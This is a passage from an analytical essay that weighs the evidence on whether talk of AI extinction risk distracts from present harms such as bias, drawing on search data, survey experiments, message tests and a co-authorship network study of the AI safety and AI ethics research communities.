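On these assumptions, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction lowered interest in copyright by 0.3 standard deviations (95% interval 0.1 to 0.4) and raised interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, by 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5). A change of 0.3 is modest, about enough to move a subject from its median week to its 62nd-percentile week. Ten of the 14 estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Besides the two above, the exceptions were a rise of 0.4 for Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and a fall of 0.1 for the phrase "AI ethics".

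Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation after the warnings of spring 2023, and searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations. If the model is right, both would have risen slightly more without the warnings. The shortfall for "AI ethics" is tiny, but that term is the closest in the list to the field that critics say is losing attention.

The analyst doesn't think the model is accurate and calls its results weak evidence. A televised hearing about AI that covered both extinction and racial bias would raise searches for both, and the model could wrongly show this as an effect of one on the other. The analyst also tested whether interest in extinction raised searches for five well-known people who warn about it. It did for four, but the estimate for Yudkowsky was only 0.1, a third of the estimate for the Algorithmic Justice League, which would be strange if the model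 measured what it was meant to.

Critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. Bender, Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps around that time. Journalists who cover a warning often interview someone who disagrees with it, so the argument over extinction may have made these critics better known. Their new followers may have been interested mainly in the argument and learned little about biased software.

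Later search data suggest that extinction never had much of the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examines Google data up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, and were otherwise extremely rare. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news coverage of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" rose at the same time, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the small rise for extinction to the suicide story. If they are right, a present harm briefly drew attention towards extinction. This is a single episode, though, and people can read about a subject without searching for it.

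### From worry to agenda

Richards later made the claim more specific in an interview. He said politicians remember only a few points from any discussion and will certainly remember extinction, so they are less likely to remember a warning that lenders shouldn't rely on biased models for mortgage decisions.

Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show whether one danger displaces another on institutional agendas, because their participants could give every danger the highest rating. A minister could do the same in a survey but raise only three subjects at a cabinet meeting and leave out bias, so individual concern doesn't always lead to institutional attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, also finds that the experiments don't settle questions about agendas, funding and regulation. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez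 Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Two events in the autumn of 2023 give conflicting evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI followed months of warnings about extinction, but it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini, who had complained that month about talk of extinction, still called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers defended this by saying that other national and international bodies were already dealing with those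 harms.

Format may partly explain the difference. An executive order can always have another section, while a summit has a fixed number of sessions, which resemble the slots in Richards's account. Neither event shows what would have happened without the warnings. The order might have included more on bias, or the White House might not have written it at all.

In a March 2026 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Swoboda and colleagues examine the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if these effects occur, the talk distracts from present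 harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Swoboda and colleagues find the causal step in the distraction argument weakest. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported".

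That conclusion is reasonable if it means that critics haven't proved their case, but it is weaker as evidence that distraction doesn't happen. Newsom's veto shows that one governor wasn't distracted, but California's legislators had already spent time passing the bill. Swoboda and colleagues also rely heavily on the 2023 search data, which their own analyst calls weak. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The group's reconstruction has no premise about finite attention, so it leaves the mechanism that Richards and colleagues describe largely unexamined.

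Narayanan, one of the critics who gained followers in 2023, has since said that he was wrong about distraction. He separates worries about individual opinion from worries about the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks events have supported neither. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they have generally been unwilling to work together. This is his impression of several years of American policy rather than a measurement, but he had no obvious reason to want this conclusion.

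A commentator who welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's study goes further, arguing that a rise in one worry about AI usually raises the others, and that learning of a new danger rarely makes the old ones less frightening. The February results on capability fit this claim, since headlines about extinction also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm. The June results neither confirm nor refute it. The commentator allows for exceptions when money for prevention is limited, and in politics, where opponents tend to pick the weakest item on a list of worries and ignore the rest. Many complaints about distraction arise in these two situations.

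### The comparison with climate change

People who reject the distraction claim sometimes compare AI with the environment. They point out that campaigners who warn of climate tipping points and human extinction are seldom accused of distracting from overfishing or the loss of birds. They argue that nobody should expect long-term and present dangers from AI to compete for attention either.

The analyst of the search data doubts this comparison. Hardly anyone cares about the harm warming does now but dismisses the harm it may do later, whereas many people take that view of AI. The few environmentalists who care only about present harms do complain that climate change gets all the attention. Their complaint has some basis, since air pollution contributes to around a tenth of deaths worldwide.

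Rob Wiblin asked Santosh Harish whether the world should have concentrated on air pollution. Harish didn't think climate change had been a distraction. He said that rich countries took up climate change after they had largely cleaned their air, and that poor countries never forgot about pollution. Over the past decade, people's exposure to dirty outdoor air has fallen in richer countries and stayed flat at a terrible level in poorer ones. These trends don't rule out some distraction, because exposure might have fallen more if nobody had talked about the climate.

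The comparison also fails for remedies. Closing a coal power station reduces both soot and carbon dioxide, so a campaigner against either can support it. Training a chatbot to present several views of assisted dying does not stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Some people who want to halt the development of superintelligence reply that a halt would help with present harms too, or at least give people time to deal with them. This is true of harms that grow as AI becomes more powerful, but a halt would do little for a user whose chatbot already caricatures her religion.

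Richards compares AI today to climate science in the 1970s, before the data were clear. He says he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence were as good as the evidence on warming was around 2000. For him, whether a warning is a distraction depends on how likely the danger is. The analyst came to a similar view, that people should argue about the size of the risks instead, since agreement on that would end the dispute over distraction. Agreement might end the dispute, but the two dangers would still compete for a fixed number of sessions at a summit.

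### Which warnings make people want to act?

Some people who fear catastrophe now think that talking about extinction is a poor way to prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to press for regulation of AI, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and least compelling reasons to do something such as sign a petition.

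Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents more often rejected the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk did worst. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and reached only fourth place among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues interpret this result as showing that messages about concrete harms work better than messages about abstract ones. It doesn't show that messages about present harms work better than messages about catastrophe, because those about weapons of mass destruction, a concern of catastrophic-risk work, did better than those about inequality, a central concern of AI ethics. The test included no messages about viewpoint balance or whose values AI follows, so it doesn't show whether messages about pluralistic alignment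 would influence anyone.

The test also cannot show distraction, because its method makes the themes compete. A respondent can choose only one of four messages as the most compelling, even if they would have acted on all four. Each theme also has only three messages, so a single weak one can lower the theme's average a lot. The mental health average was low mainly because of one message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

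Together with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the test suggests that people can come to find catastrophe more plausible without wanting to do much about it. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people's wish to avoid thinking about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and their having no personal experience comparable to an AI takeover. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI.

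One strategy relies on attention spreading from one danger to another. Anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help prevent catastrophe. The strategy's proponents point out that air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into a single political cause, the environment. But they say this outcome isn't guaranteed. Parliaments might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public but do nothing about biological weapons.

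### Does talk of bias draw attention from catastrophe?

The opposite accusation, that arguments about political bias distract from preventing catastrophe, has had much less scrutiny. No published experiment seems to have tested whether debate about bias or "woke AI" makes people less concerned about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi could have answered part of the question, since one of their groups read only headlines about immediate risks. They chart that group's ratings of existential risk but report no estimate of how the headlines changed those ratings. Their data are public, so another researcher could estimate the effect.

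The effect need not be the same in both directions. One reader of the study argued that people who think a short-term problem is the real problem with AI will look for clever fixes to it, draw money and talent away from alignment, and then feel free to build any system that doesn't show that fault. A politician who thought the main danger was a left-wing chatbot might reason this way and lose interest once a test showed that the chatbot was neutral, though the reader offers no evidence that politicians do.

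The commentator who thinks worries about AI usually reinforce each other makes an exception here. In this account, AI ethics has so discredited the word "safety" among American officials and members of Congress that people who warn of extinction struggle to be heard, although many officials listen once someone explains the danger. If so, officials dismiss the subject because they assume it means censorship, not because they lack time for it. The Trump administration did remove "safety" from the name of its AI institute in 2025, but that doesn't show whether officials became less willing to hear about extinction.

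Researchers could test this directly by showing some participants headlines about "woke AI" and others headlines about an unrelated subject, then asking everyone to choose three topics for a congressional hearing on AI. The three-topic limit would make the choice more like those politicians face. The researchers could also compare Republicans with Democrats, and use the word "safety" in only half the questionnaires to separate the effect of the word from the effect of the subject.

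## How do the two camps describe, publish with and cite each other?

Researchers also argue over the word "safety". If it means only preventing extinction, it excludes harms such as an arrest caused by biased software. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to most of the other labels as well. "Ethics" is an odd name for only one side, because the other side's longtermism is also a moral theory. "Near-term" can make people who study discrimination sound short-sighted, and "long-term" flatters people who study extinction.

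Bristow and colleagues also complain that "alignment" suggests two well-defined things that only need lining up. Nobody has settled whether AI should follow people's goals, interests or preferences, or how to combine the wishes of many people. Even a sincere preference can mislead, because disadvantaged people often learn to expect little. A model trained on their requests could learn those low expectations along with their values, which is a problem for anyone working on pluralistic alignment. However, they mostly describe the wider quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety.

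### What each side says about the other

Bristow and colleagues capitalise "Ethics" and "Alignment" when they mean the stereotypes, which they set out in order to reject.

| | Ethics, in the stereotype | Alignment, in the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Bias, inequality, mistreated workers and similar harms | Extinction caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals |
| Source of the problem | Prejudice and unequal institutions, which technology amplifies | The difficulty of expressing human aims in code |
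| Excitement about recent AI | Unjustified | Justified |
| Developers' power over the outcome | Large, so they bear responsibility | Limited by economic and geopolitical competition |

The insults between the two camps match the stereotypes. Emily Bender wrote that elites who worry about extinction are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Another critic called such fears "problems that it would be nice to have". One critic of AI ethics dismissed its concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues", and others treated them as a contest for status.

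These descriptions don't match what the people described say about their own work. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe, also worries that powerful people will use AI against everyone else. MacAskill, who has spent years on existential risk, says AI safety has always been about who should guide the future. On the ethics side, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wrote a well-known paper measuring how accurately commercial software identified the gender of people from different groups, which is information a customer of any political party could want.

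The critic's line about extinction resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that they would love to have the problem of whose values a superintelligence should follow. The critic meant that the danger is remote, while Yudkowsky and Soares meant that the question of values comes later, but in both cases people who work on the problem hear that their life's work is a luxury.

Bristow and colleagues collected these complaints without counting them, so they can't show how common such contempt is. To protect individuals, they also withheld several references, including the source of "pet issues", so readers can't check the context. They think the media exaggerate the conflict. A collection of quotations probably exaggerates it too, because it misses scholars who respect the other side's work without saying so.

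Their main objection to the two-camp picture is that too many people have views that don't fit it, including open-source programmers, security professionals, regulators and people who want AI to advance faster. The two camps also both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, want regulation, and fear that flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove later. Bristow and colleagues value what they call surprising validators, people who publicly agree with the other side. Narayanan is a good example, because he admitted that he was wrong about distraction.

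Pluralism appears in their article mainly as a way to bring the camps together. One of their five suggestions is to develop democratic processes for governing AI, and their examples include the Collective Intelligence Project's public assemblies, OpenAI's grants for democratic input and the use of social choice theory. They don't assign this work to either camp.

They think the remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely AI is to escape human control. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace much of the dispute over risk to what researchers think intelligence is. "Realists" think it is one general capacity that any system can have more or less of, while "pluralists" think it is many separate abilities, each suited to a particular setting. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking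 distance and direction, which would work badly in a forest.

When larger models do better on many tests, realists see general intelligence emerging and worry about superintelligence, while pluralists see better scores on those tests and worry about particular uses. This kind of pluralism isn't necessarily connected to pluralistic alignment, since someone could believe in a single general intelligence and still want it to respect many moralities. Oldenburg and colleagues rely on examples from the literature and didn't survey researchers, so it isn't clear how often the two beliefs go together. They also allow for a middle position that takes both kinds of risk seriously.

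### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used a keyword search and a language-model filter to narrow these to 6,442 papers on either subject. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. They then linked each pair of co-authors, excluding anyone with just one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 authors.

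Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measure it as the share of connections that join two members of the same group. That share is 83.1% among authors and 71.2% among papers, where two papers are connected if they share an author. The figure for papers is lower partly because one person who publishes in both fields can connect many papers in one field to papers in the other.

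If the groups were about equal in size and people chose co-authors without regard to subject, roughly half of all connections would stay within a group. The 83.1% figure is well above that, but part of the difference comes from the method. An author's label depends on the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, which makes their labels more likely to match. Two people who have written only two papers, both together, will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller tested the figure by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the link between a paper and its authors' labels, so it can't correct for this problem.

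They also describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right by their own definitions. An author is purely safety only if all of their papers match safety keywords and no ethics keywords. A paper written with a pure ethics author would count towards both authors' records, so at least one of them would stop being pure. Pure authors from opposite sides can therefore never be co-authors, and homophily among pure authors would have to be 100%.

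The published figures are consistent with assigning every researcher to one of two groups. Safety researchers have 73.5% of their connections with one another, and ethics researchers 68.2%. For every 100 connections between the groups, this implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 connections, or 83.1%, are within a group. The same calculation gives 71.2% for papers. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned authors with mixed records to whichever side they leaned towards. If so, a connection between two co-authors who each do 60% safety and 40% ethics would count as evidence that researchers collaborate mostly within their own field.

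Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 51.0% have mixed records, 27.0% are pure safety and 22.0% are pure ethics. The share who bridge the divide is probably well below half, since only 9.5% of papers match keywords from both lists. Some of the keywords are broad. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "misinformation", so an engineer with nine papers on jailbreaking and one that mentions misinformation has a mixed record.

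### How far apart are the two groups?

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate researchers. If Ana has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Chloe, Ana and Chloe are two steps apart.

| Pair of authors | Linked within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
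| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

A path of at most five steps connects 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each side. With shuffled labels the figure would be 21.5%, so the divide makes some difference. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five steps, so an ethics researcher can, on average, reach a larger share of safety researchers than of other ethics researchers. Within seven steps, the figure for pairs from opposite sides is only one percentage point below the average for pairs from the same side, and that gap isn't statistically significant.

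Ethics researchers are more loosely connected to one another than safety researchers are, perhaps because philosophers and lawyers more often write alone, as LaCroix did. The close ties among safety researchers raise the average that Roytburg and Miller use for comparison, so some of the distance between the camps has nothing to do with hostility.

They warn that the two fields depend on a handful of people to connect them. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. Shuffling the field labels lowers that share to 52.9%. Authors with many co-authors connect everyone in a network like this, so only about five of the 58 percentage points are specific to the divide. For the top 5% of authors, the share is 88.1% with the real labels and 86.4% with shuffled ones.

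The evidence for fragility is weaker than it sounds for the same reason. Losing a few prolific professors would disrupt any research community. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero, both with the real labels and with shuffled ones. After 200 removals, the top 5% still lay on 50.8% of paths, compared with 47.5% with shuffled labels.

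None of this measures competition, since two groups that never write together can still apply to the same donor. If anything, a real gap in co-authorship would suggest that few people have the skills for both jobs, which would make c, the share of new work in one field that would otherwise have gone to the other, fairly low. It would also suggest a low s, because people who don't work together have fewer chances to use each other's methods. Both guesses apply to ethics and safety and don't carry over easily to engineers who train models on diverse preferences.

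### Where pluralistic alignment falls in the count

The keywords that Roytburg and Miller print include none for pluralism, so their data may leave out some of the field's best-known papers. The roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, which gave pluralistic alignment its vocabulary, appeared in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the twelve conferences, but its title and abstract contain none of the printed keywords. The paper is missing from the data unless it matched an unprinted term, which is possible because the printed lists are shorter than the totals Roytburg and Miller give.

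Conitzer and colleagues presented their 2024 position paper on social choice at the same conference. Specialists in collective decisions wrote it with Stuart Russell, a leading researcher on loss of control who wrote a book about the problem of controlling AI. The paper therefore connects pluralism and existential safety, but its title includes "human feedback", a safety keyword. Unless the abstract also contains an ethics keyword, the study would record the paper as a collaboration among safety researchers.

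A third example is the paper on the Collective Intelligence Project's experiment with Anthropic, in which the public helped write a model's principles. It appeared in 2024 at FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Readers could reasonably classify it as ethics because of the conference, safety because of the company, or pluralism because of the subject.

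The safety group doesn't match existential safety any better. Only one of the eight headings in the safety keyword list is about catastrophe and extinction. The instructions to the language model use a paper on making language models less likely to produce harmful content as an example of AI safety. A researcher who works on stopping chatbots from insulting people would therefore count as part of the safety group, even if they reject concerns about extinction.

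Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in a 2025 review that AI safety is broader than existential risk, and Roytburg and Miller's definition supports them. If they are right, much of the "safety" side in any such count has no stake in the dispute over extinction, and a collaboration between safety and ethics may include no one who works on existential safety. Kasirzadeh is hard to place in either camp. She has also written with Sorensen about how well the models that score answers during training can adapt to different values.

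### Journals, conferences and forums

The choice of conferences also matters. Two of the twelve specialize in AI ethics: FAccT and the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Together they supply 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, about a fifth. More than nine in ten of the papers at each passed both filters. The closest to a specialist safety conference is SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning and supplies 112 papers. Most of the other safety papers come from large general conferences.

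A lot of writing on existential safety never goes to a conference. Critch and Christiano argued about research priorities in the comments under an online essay. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book and a website, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published their work on coups as a report. Other researchers post mainly on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where no editor has to approve the work and readers comment after publication. Roytburg and Miller exclude such writing and preprints because neither has passed peer review, and because authors often post preprints of papers they later present at conferences.

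That rule makes sense for a study of academic conferences, but it also excludes many of the people most committed to preventing extinction, who may work mainly with one another. If they do, the gap between them and AI ethics is wider than one would infer from the 83.1% figure. The count would then exaggerate the divide between safety and ethics in general while leaving out the most isolated group.

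The same rule also excludes papers on pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works on pluralism and neighbouring subjects. Of these, 29 meet its strict test, which requires a paper to specify both what kind of pluralism it aims for and whose answers it uses as the standard. Only 18 of the 29 have been peer reviewed, so a count of reviewed conference papers would miss at least 11, or 38%.

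The field also has its own workshops. Kazeev and Phan presented a paper at the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at ICML 2026 in Seoul that calls the field's main aim dangerous, so the organisers were evidently willing to include such criticism. Roytburg and Miller count workshop papers only if a conference publishes them in its official proceedings, so debates of this kind can be missing from a network like theirs.

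Roytburg and Miller wrote their paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose conference is meant to bring the camps together. They note that the conference's call for papers still puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. They suggest joint tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields.

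Some joint work already happens outside conferences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 90 contributors. They include Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who both warn of extinction, and Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, who have criticised the AI safety community's priorities or methods. The list also includes Conitzer, Kasirzadeh and two of the three people who wrote the report on AI-enabled coups. If Roytburg and Miller treated the safety report as a paper, it would create more than 4,000 pairs of co-authors. However, many contributors may only have advised on it, and being listed together doesn't show that they worked closely together or agreed.

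The list of contributors also doesn't show what the report covers. Roytburg and Miller complain that the 2025 edition concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness, though its contributors included Deborah Raji, who has studied the auditing of facial recognition. A critic could say that the editors invited fairness experts but gave them little space, and checking that would require reading the report itself.

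### What reference lists show

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship rather than citations because a citation can mean almost anything, from deep influence to courtesy. They accept that ideas may pass between the camps even where researchers don't write together. Wu and Bodhwani sort pluralism papers by aim and population rather than by whom they cite. They name research that treats disagreement between annotators as information, work on cultural alignment, and personalization as neighbouring fields, but not existential safety.

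Sorensen and colleagues, for example, take their definition of alignment partly from a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others, six years before Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team. They also cite work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that are too hard for people to check unaided. They suggest that an Overton pluralistic model could help by showing the person judging an answer several reasonable ones side by side. If that worked, pluralism research would benefit catastrophic-risk work, but they don't test the idea.

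Sorensen and colleagues also cite Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay on why deep learning might make AI hard to align, but they list it among works on whether the people who build and rate models are representative. A program counting citations between the two fields would record this as influence, even though the roadmap makes no use of her argument about alignment.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, by Dan Hendrycks, Critch and others, appears in two of the lists. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it as a dataset for testing whether a model covers a range of values. LaCroix cites it in a footnote among works expressing concern about hypothetical future AI. The same footnote cites Bostrom, Bengio, Critch and Russell, and others, so his list includes plenty of existential-safety research. He mentions most of these works there to illustrate the literature's concerns, before turning to systems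 already in use.

Kazeev and Phan draw on both camps. Their first sentence cites Bostrom and Russell as evidence that alignment has become central to AI research, and their references also include Bender, Gebru and Buolamwini. In discussing pluralism, they use safety research on scalable oversight to argue that raters who lack expertise reward answers that merely sound competent. This point counts against the pluralists because it gives a reason to distrust the human preferences on which much pluralist work relies.

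| Paper | Existential-safety or related work it cites | What it uses the work for |
|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues, 2024 | Leike and others; Cotra; research on scalable oversight | A definition, a passing reference and a possible application |
| LaCroix, 2026 | Bostrom; Bengio; Critch and Russell; others | Mostly a contrast with his own subject |
| Kazeev and Phan, 2026 | Bostrom; Russell; research on scalable oversight | Background and part of the argument |

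Three papers are far too few to show a trend. The two from 2026 cite Bostrom and the one from 2024 doesn't, but the three are also different kinds of paper. LaCroix is a philosopher writing about alignment in general, and Kazeev and Phan argue against the field's main aim, while Sorensen and colleagues wanted definitions that engineers could use.

The examples also show only pluralism papers citing safety work. *ARCHES*, Critch and Krueger's agenda for existential safety, couldn't have cited the roadmap, which came out four years later. A fair test would match recent existential-safety agendas, including those on forums, with pluralism papers from the same years. Researchers would then need to read each citation in context and record whether the citing author used the work, disputed it or only mentioned it. Cotra's essay would count as mentioned, and the research on scalable oversight as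 used.
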